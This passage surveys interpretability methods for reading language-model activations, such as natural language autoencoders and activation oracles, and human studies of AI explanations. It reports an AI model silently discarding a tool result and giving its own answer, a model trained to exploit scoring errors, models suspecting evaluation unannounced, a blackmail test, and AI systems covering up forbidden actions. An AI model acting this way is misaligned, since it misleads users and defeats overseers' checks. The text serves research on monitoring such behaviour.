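| Activation oracle | One or more lists from one layer | The answer to a question |

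### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation list h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples in which they know whether the concept is present. They used this method to find chess concepts in AlphaZero and early commitment to an answer in reasoning models. A probe tests only for the concept its makers thought of, and it may instead detect something that accompanies it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes on activations from language models that each kept a word secret. The probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But the training and test examples came from the same models, so the probes may have learned to recognise the models rather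 than the words.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It rewrites the activation list as a sum of fixed patterns:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training determines the patterns d₁ to dₘ, which stay the same for every text. The numbers f₁ to fₘ measure how active each feature is, and nearly all of them are zero for any one list. A person or another model must work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that a method with a fixed set of features cannot express a concept outside that set. Any part of h that the sum does not reproduce also remains unexplained.

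An attribution graph connects such features across layers and tokens and estimates how much each contributed to the others and to one output. The diagram of the preeclampsia case was an attribution graph. Attribution graphs are the only method in the table that traces how information moves through the network. However, any gaps in the features carry over to the graph, and each new output needs its own graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the results of both methods as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully.

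### From activation to text and back

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026 to get descriptions that people can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a language model. The first, the model under study, stays unchanged. The second, the activation verbaliser V, receives one of the first model's activation lists in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The third, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list.

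Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training uses the reconstruction error instead:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description written by V from h

The double bars stand for the length of a list, so L is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list. The reconstructor learns to reduce this distance directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

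Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance from the activations is 0.5 to h̄ and 0.15 to their reconstructions, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so even in this one layer, 20% to 40% of the variation was lost in converting the activations to text and back.

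L does not require the description to be readable or true, and in some early runs the score rose while the text degenerated into gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Before the main training, they trained both halves on pairs of activations and summaries. This alone gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, but the verbaliser first learned to describe activations from one model's guesses about another. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

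They also checked whether the two halves had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the fraction only slightly. A code that depended on particular words or their order would probably not have survived these changes.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the model's internal state at the line break, before any of the second line had been written, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

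To test whether the model was using this plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the reconstructor on both versions and took the difference:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model continue:

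h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked in only about half of the attempts, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may depend more on another layer or be spread over several tokens.

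Adding a "mouse" pattern might also just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of one token of the formula and changed the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. The edit contained no number the model could have copied. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not recur when the researchers tried the public version of the model.

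### A tool result that the model ignored

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes disregarded surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A user who saw only the reply would have assumed that the code had produced 491.

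A record of the tool call would show the mismatch but not its cause. The model could have misread the result or had its own answer. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that number when it wrote the reply. As in the addition case, the number came from a process that the reply didn't describe.

Some descriptions also mentioned deception, which would be a much more serious finding. They did so only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

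They checked the main finding with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem. The final answer drew on both these features and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the features. This supports the explanation that the model had precomputed an answer. It does not settle the question of deception, where the evidence is the position of a few words in the verbaliser's output.

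### Invented details

The descriptions of the couplet included a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Such inventions are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the text the model had read. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the writing quality declined.

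A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirming anything important with another method.

Readers can easily catch the verbaliser inventing a jacket by checking the prompt, but they have no text against which to check an invented suspicion or intention. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could also infer something that the activation does not contain, which a probe is too simple to do.

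### One layer and one token at a time

Each autoencoder reads only the layer it was trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used four that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models, including one for layer 53 of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each description covers one token and is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 1,000-token prompt at just one of the Llama model's 80 layers would therefore take about half a million tokens.

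The choice of layer can determine what an investigator finds. In one test, Anthropic used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. The training gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring errors. An autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned individual habits but not what connected them.

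Anthropic reports that an AI investigator without access to the training data identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts when it used the first of these autoencoders, and in less than 3% when it used other tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting the scoring program. A success rate of 12% to 15% is low, but an ordinary conversation with the model would be very unlikely to reveal such a motive.

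Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so in its response. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of at least one referred to an evaluation. They counted 26% of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The figure generally fell when they made test questions more realistic, and it rose and fell as expected when they changed the relevant activations. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects something the model doesn't write.

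But in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method found fewer signs of suspicion than appeared in the model's own text. The suspicious passage was a small part of a long response, so the randomly chosen tokens usually missed it. Even the descriptions of the tokens right next to it didn't mention suspicion. A lack of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model suspected nothing. The percentages are mainly useful for comparing tests, because sampling more than 50 tokens would raise them all.

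### Asking questions about activations

The reader of an autoencoder's description cannot choose its subject. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a row of placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At an early layer they add the other model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

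h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The added list is rescaled to the length of h but keeps its direction, so activations from different layers have a similar scale. The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Its tasks were to answer questions about another model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the activations it was given.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that conceal information, including 20 that had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, they taught models facts about fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. For open models, it correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as the person's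 favourite food, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle. These scores are low but important, because the answers were not in the text the model had read.

The question can also help the oracle guess. If an investigator asks whether a model assumed the user was a Russian speaker, the oracle can plausibly answer yes without using any information from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that slightly rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often answer even when they have little basis for doing so.

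### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on activations from the model being examined can make the oracle worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked the oracles for the word. The table gives the results for copies that offered helpful hints and had learned only from examples of the game.

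| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The copy under examination | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy became bad at reporting "leaf" but could often still report "moon". When a single model hid both words, the same oracle still found "moon" much more easily than "leaf".

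Probes could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the word had reached the oracle but was missing from its answers. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's special training in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word recovered more than when they did this in other layers. They tested only one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret. The experiment still shows that a concept can be present even when an oracle does not report it.

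### How sure an oracle is

A confidence score would help if it separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of getting such a score, using four oracles, 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. In one method, they asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In another, they gave it the list of 20 words and calculated the probability it assigned to each.

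The "separation" columns give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 0.5 for a useless confidence score and 1 for a perfect one.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, from the list | Separation, written rating | Separation, from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.936 |
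| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.959 |

The written confidence ratings were no use for identifying correct answers. Gemma-2-9B's rating was almost always 100, and Qwen3.6-27B's ratings were higher on average when its answers were wrong. The same oracles did far better with the list, because words such as "secret" and "password" were no longer alternatives to the right one. They had evidently extracted more information from the activations than their free answers showed.

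An investigator looking for an unknown goal has no list to offer, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question 20 times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. With moderate randomness, this gave a separation of 0.72 to 0.89. The method is usable for deciding which answers to check first, but it takes 20 times as much computation.

### Whether verbalisers add to the transcript

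Reading activations is worthwhile only if an investigator learns something from them that the conversation does not show. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions with one or two details changed. A second language model then tried to pick the true one, given either the verbaliser's description of one token near the end of the conversation or the transcript up to that token.

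Some false versions sound wrong even to someone with no evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description or transcript from a different conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of false versions ranked below the true one, and the gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that was covered. For Qwen, the descriptions scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%, while the transcripts scored 0.999 against a floor of 0.603, a gain of 99.7%. Gemma's descriptions had a gain of about 25%. The descriptions were much more useful for telling which of several conversations an account belonged to. They conveyed the subject but not the details, which agrees with what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found about themes and specifics.

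This comparison puts the verbaliser at a disadvantage. One activation near the end of a conversation is unlikely to contain every detail, and no description of it can beat the transcript on facts that the transcript contains. Denamganaï also tested a question that the transcript cannot settle: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a model reading them could recover little of the information. An activation oracle prompted simply to describe the text also fell short of the probe.

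This result counts against verbalisers more than the first test does, because it concerns the kind of fact they are supposed to reveal. It conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's results on models' suspicion of being tested, because Anthropic used a much larger model, read 50 tokens per response instead of one, and looked for a broad theme. A verbaliser may well reveal that a model is treating a task as a test but miss the particular cause of an answer.

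Denamganaï also proves that the reconstruction score cannot reveal such failures. If the verbaliser always wrote "trusts" where it should write "distrusts", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a person would read the opposite of the truth. The proof shows only that a high score is compatible with such a swap. In practice, Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in Gemma's autoencoder but not in Qwen's, and this convention did not explain the poor results. Denamganaï also cites an autoencoder that other researchers had deliberately started off with implausible descriptions. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as the standard one, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

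### A learning process in one number

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reduces a stretch of learning to a single number, whereas a verbaliser writes several paragraphs about one moment. The number is designed for people who teach robots by giving feedback. They often see a robot fail repeatedly and conclude that it isn't learning, when it may be revising its expectations after every failure.

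The robot in their simulation learns by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it compares this estimate with what happened:

δₜ = rₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward it just received, and γ, which was 0.95, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The prediction error δₜ is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. Hilpert and colleagues define "Insight" as the average size of the last N errors:

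Insightₜ = (1/N) × (|δₜ₋₁| + |δₜ₋₂| + … + |δₜ₋ₙ|), with n = N

They set N to 5 and simulated a cleaning robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot received a reward of 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. They ran 300 rounds with each of five random starting points.

Early on, the signal jumped after every reward or penalty. Once the robot settled on a route, the peak moved backwards from the exit towards the start, as the robot learned which earlier steps led to the reward. The highest peaks came in the first 2,400 steps, before the rewards visibly increased. The signal then faded, except at the vases. The robot rarely hit a vase after the early rounds, and each collision corrected only a tenth of the error in its estimate, so the signal was still large at the next collision.

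These results support the claim that the number follows the learning process. It is calculated directly from the errors the robot learns from, so no separate explainer can invent details. But averaging the absolute values of those errors discards most of the information about what happened. An unexpected gain of 1 gives a signal of 0.2 if the other four errors are zero, but so does an unexpected loss of 1, and so do five errors of 0.2 in a row. The number also does not show which action caused the surprise or what the robot now expects.

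Hilpert and colleagues deliberately left out whether a surprise was good or bad, because both kinds can be equally instructive. A low value may mean that the robot has mastered the task or that it has settled into a bad habit that no longer surprises it, and a teacher has to watch its behaviour to tell which. A high value can also mislead, because partly random rewards would keep causing prediction errors after the robot had learned everything it could. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested whether the signal helps human teachers.

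### Anthropic's decision of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts work together. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs came out of that programme. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

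One reason to read the internal state directly is that models write out less of their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to act this way before a theory of the whole network exists.

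Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and seven colleagues, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. Both decisions are judgments about where a limited number of researchers can do the most good. They don't show that a complete account is impossible, though both teams had spent years attempting one.

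Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. When Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, it had already used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but it called them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. Its researchers also try to confirm what the autoencoders' descriptions suggest with independent methods before fully trusting it.

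## What people learn from one explanation or several

Even an accurate explanation helps only if readers learn something true from it. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict a model's next output, describe how the model works or find its mistakes. In some experiments, researchers instead ask people how useful they found an explanation, but the answers are evidence, at most, that the explanation seemed plausible.

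### Predicting an image classifier from its heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Each person judged 14 photographs. For each one, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw an LRP heatmap for each example, but never for the new photograph.

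People who saw heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, and those who didn't see them 55.1%. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's scores for ten labels made no significant difference. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants didn't know that proportion, but the comparison suggests that they had learned little about how the network decided.

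Participants did worst on the network's errors, where an explanation would have been most valuable. Across both groups, they were right in 79.4% of cases where the network made a correct detection, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The heatmaps for misses were often nearly blank. A heatmap can highlight evidence for a label, but it cannot mark evidence that the network needed and did not find.

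The researchers also asked which features the network was sensitive to. They sorted the answers into features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or outline, and general properties, such as background, contrast or lighting. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people who had not. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may lead people to neglect contrast and lighting, which can affect a network but have no location in the picture. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because the figures are shares, and a rise in one kind of answer means a fall in the other. The researchers also did not test how much the network depended on contrast or lighting.

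### Heatmaps, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a second explanation supplies what a heatmap lacks. They built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants. At each of 14 decisions, the agent picks an object to attack, aiming for the highest total score. It estimates six kinds of future reward separately, such as the gain from destroying an enemy fort and the loss from damaging a friendly one, and adds them up:

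Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Reward bars show the six terms for each possible action. Heatmaps show how much an estimate changes when a program alters one object on the board, for example by turning an enemy into a friend.

The participants were 124 students with no training in AI. One group saw heatmaps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Before each decision they predicted the attack, then saw the agent's move and any explanation. At the end they described the agent's method in writing, and the researchers graded the descriptions against four basic ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score.

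Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars seem to have contributed more than the heatmaps. People who saw reward bars, with or without heatmaps, scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for heatmaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). All eight people who noticed that the agent was irrationally afraid of harming its own side had seen reward bars. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that it behaved differently when close to dying had seen heatmaps. About half of all participants had seen them, though, so this is weak evidence that heatmaps taught people this.

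The better descriptions came at a cost. Participants who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only heatmaps. Anderson and colleagues also calculated how much time pressure people should feel if the burdens of the two explanations simply added up:

expected pressure with both = pressure with heatmaps + pressure with bars − pressure with neither

The group with both kinds of explanation reported significantly more strain than this. However, they could open up to four rows of heatmaps, while the heatmap group had one, so the extra strain may come from the amount of material and not from combining the two kinds.

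A better description of the agent did not reliably lead to better predictions either. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both considered the agent's own health, who was friend or enemy, and which enemies were healthiest, and picked the wrong target. If the order of the four groups were random, this ranking would occur about once in 12 decisions, so three times in 14 is suggestive but not conclusive. On another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong and the group with both explanations did best, though no better than guessing among the four quadrants. None of the groups improved over the session.

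### Reviewing an agent's search tree

The researchers, at Oregon State University, suspected that people struggled partly because this agent had no model of what would happen next. They built another that searches ahead in a game based on StarCraft II, where two AI players buy troops and send them along two lanes. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, call the full search tree a sound and complete explanation of the agent's decisions, though hard to display. The tree records the whole search, but neural networks supply the predicted positions and the estimated chances of winning. One participant in a later study asked where the percentages came from, which the tree does not show.

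Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, gave people a fixed procedure for studying the tree. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to learn from training exercises. A facilitator explains the game and the agent's goal. At every third decision, the participant then does the following:

1. Say what should happen in the next few rounds.
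2. Watch the rounds and describe what happened.
3. Explain why it happened, first without the tree and then with it.
4. Say what the agent should do differently, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.

The tree showed the agent's four best actions, the opponent's four best replies to the top action, and the position the agent predicted would follow. It extended two rounds ahead.

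Many of the 11 students studied in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) said that the procedure kept their thinking organised, but several also inferred a long-term plan from the tree. One felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy a particular enemy base. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the tree could not have shown such a plan.

In a second study, all 22 students followed the procedure with the same agent. Half could explore the full tree, while the other half saw only its top level, with a value for each action and no predicted future. Dodge and colleagues counted the written statements that clearly drew on the explanation:

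| Type of statement | Top level only | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a fault | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

People also found different kinds of fault depending on how much of the tree they saw. Those who saw the top level mostly objected to the agent's strategy, for instance because it had left money unspent. Those who saw the full tree could also compare the agent's predictions with what happened in the next round, and one noticed that the agent had been wrong about the marines. A heatmap contains no predictions that users can check this way.

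These counts measure how much people wrote, not how much of it was right, and a fuller tree gives them more to write about. The fault category also includes remarks that the explanation was confusing. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, ten only moved around the diagram or zoomed in on it, and never opened a branch that the initial view had left out.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then tested the review procedure. Two groups of experienced players received the same explanations, but only one followed the review. Players in that group were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular fault in the agent's reasoning. Their reports were also more precise, which would not be expected if the review's extra questions had only prompted them to report more. Since both groups received the same explanations, much of what people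 learned depended on how they used them.

### Which parts of a search tree people prefer

People's ratings can differ sharply from what a search used to make its choice. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, studied a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks and gets (n − 2)² points for a group of n. A Monte Carlo tree search recommended moves. The researchers generated nine kinds of explanation from its tree, and 22 people, mostly AI experts who were new to the puzzle, rated each for usefulness from 1 to 5:

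| What the explanation covers | Search statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Comparison with other moves | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The moves that follow | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

A statistical explanation might be that a move had the highest maximum score, 1,481, and that the search had evaluated it about 3.3 million times. One based on board features might be that the move leaves a larger group of one colour. People preferred the board features, perhaps because players think in those terms. But the search compares moves by their scores and visits, so the explanations people liked most described features of good positions, not necessarily why the search chose the move. Each kind of explanation also came with a different board, which may account for some of the differences in preference.

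The researchers included one deliberately deceptive explanation, which justified the recommended move with bad features and rejected another move because of good ones. It still scored 3.45 for usefulness, higher than four of the nine genuine kinds of explanation. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length and detail made it look complete and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense. Ratings like these are not a reliable way to expose a false explanation.

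### Attributions and the records of AI agents

An AI agent that works through many steps leaves a record of its actions and their results. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared such records with attributions. They began with a fixed task, deciding whether a job advertisement was for a job in information technology. When they changed the advertisements slightly, the ranking of the most important words stayed much the same for a simple statistical classifier (rank correlation 0.86) but changed more for a small neural network (0.61). These correlations measure stability rather than faithfulness, since an attribution method that ignored the model completely could be perfectly stable.

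For the agents, GPT-5 read the record of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked six kinds of error. One was losing track of the state of the task, such as which flights a customer had booked. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5 marked this error in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with the error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

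These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but elsewhere the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes for the same tasks. The pattern did not recur in a second set of 33 web research tasks, where GPT-5 marked the error slightly less often in failed runs than in successful ones (a ratio of 0.90). Only two of those runs succeeded, which is too few to confirm or refute the pattern.

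Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attributions cannot reliably show where a long agent run failed. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, trained a small model to predict success from the marks and used SHAP to rank them. The marks do not record when an error happened, so no attribution over them could have identified the step where a run failed. The researchers accept that attributions for a single step can be informative if they come with the agent's alternatives and the state of the task at that point.

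A person can learn more from a record of an agent's steps and an attribution together than from either alone, if they use the record first. Suppose an agent rebooks a flight that the customer has already cancelled. The person can find the step where this happened in the record, and an attribution for that step might then indicate whether the cancellation message influenced the agent at all. Neither explanation would show how the model represented the booking in its activations.

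### When two explanations agree

SHAP ranked losing track of the task second among the six kinds of error, and the comparison of failed and successful airline runs ranked it first. Both methods used the same marks from GPT-5, so their results don't independently confirm each other. If GPT-5 tended to overlook some tracking errors, or to see them where there were none, both results would be wrong in the same way.

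A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question about a model correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94

If two explanation methods are each right 80% of the time and always make the same errors, they always agree, but the answer they agree on is still right only 80% of the time. The second method then makes people more confident without giving them any new information.

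Integrated gradients and Shapley values both miss inputs that matter only in combination, so their agreement is no evidence about whether a model relies on such combinations. A second method is more useful if it would fail for different reasons. For example, researchers edited the photographs to check the heatmaps that highlighted the photographer's tag.

### Language models that narrate heatmaps and circuits

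Another way to combine explanations is to have a language model describe them in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that analyses OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion weights. ELIA produces heatmaps, compares a prompt's activations with those of known types of task, and draws circuits, which are similar to attribution graphs. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL, writes an explanation of each result from a picture of it and a summary of the data.

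ELIA then splits the explanation into separate statements and checks them against the data:

| What the narration describes | Statements that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmaps | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Integrated gradients heatmaps | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Occlusion heatmaps | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
| Types of task (four displays) | 150 of 155 | 96.8% |
| Circuits (three displays) | 297 of 308 | 96.4% |

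About one in nine statements about the heatmaps failed, so a narration that makes many statements is likely to contain a mistake. Not all the statements that passed are true of OLMo-2 either. A program checks the numbers, but Qwen2.5-VL, which wrote the explanation, also picks out the statements and judges those that a program cannot check. Eidt and Feldhus use fixed rules to try to limit this circularity, but a statement that the early layers encode the basic elements of the text still passed partly because it matched a "well-established general principle". Such a statement could pass for almost any language model, whatever its activations.

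Other statements passed because the checker confirmed only part of them. According to one narration, the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured that the model answered "Paris". The checker confirmed that "of" had an average attribution of 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That supports the claim that the heatmap highlighted the word, but not the explanation of what the word did. The percentages also measure only how well the text matches the data. If the heatmap is unfaithful to the model, even a perfect narration of the heatmap will be unfaithful to the model. In the narrated search tree with two different risks for the same move, by contrast, the data were probably right and the text was wrong.

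Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science students. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and experts 100%, with no significant link between experience and score. The researchers take this as a sign that the narrations helped beginners, but nobody used ELIA without the narrations, so the questions may have been easy. Eighteen people are also too few to rule out a link. The students rated the heatmap lowest for ease of use and found it confusing, even with an explanation in words beside it.

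### What a combined display should state about its omissions

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation come in a "Minimal Explanation Packet" with three parts: the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and the results of checks on its reliability. This would help a reader to judge what the explanation contains. A fourth part should list what it leaves out, in terms specific enough to prevent the mistakes that people made in these experiments:

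| Part of the display | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | The output and baseline it refers to; that it cannot mark missing evidence, combinations of inputs or general properties such as lighting |
| Search tree | How many actions it hides and how many rounds ahead it stops; that its values come from a network whose activations it omits |
| Record of an agent's steps | Which events the program logged; that the reason for a step may not be among them |
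| Narration | Which statements a program checked against the data, and which rest on a language model's judgement |
| All of them together | Which parts use the same data or method; which stages of the computation none of them covers |

For example, a note that the tree ends after two rounds would have given the student who was certain of a long-term plan a reason to doubt it. The most important notes have to be in the initial view, since nearly half of the people with an interactive tree never expanded it. They also have to be short, because people who saw everything in the tank game were already overloaded. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users call up further explanations when they need them, which would also suit longer notes.

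None of these experiments tested whether such notes work. A fair test would compare how well people predict the model's behavior or find its faults with and without the notes. Asking people whether they found the notes useful would reveal little, as the deceptive explanation in SameGame shows.
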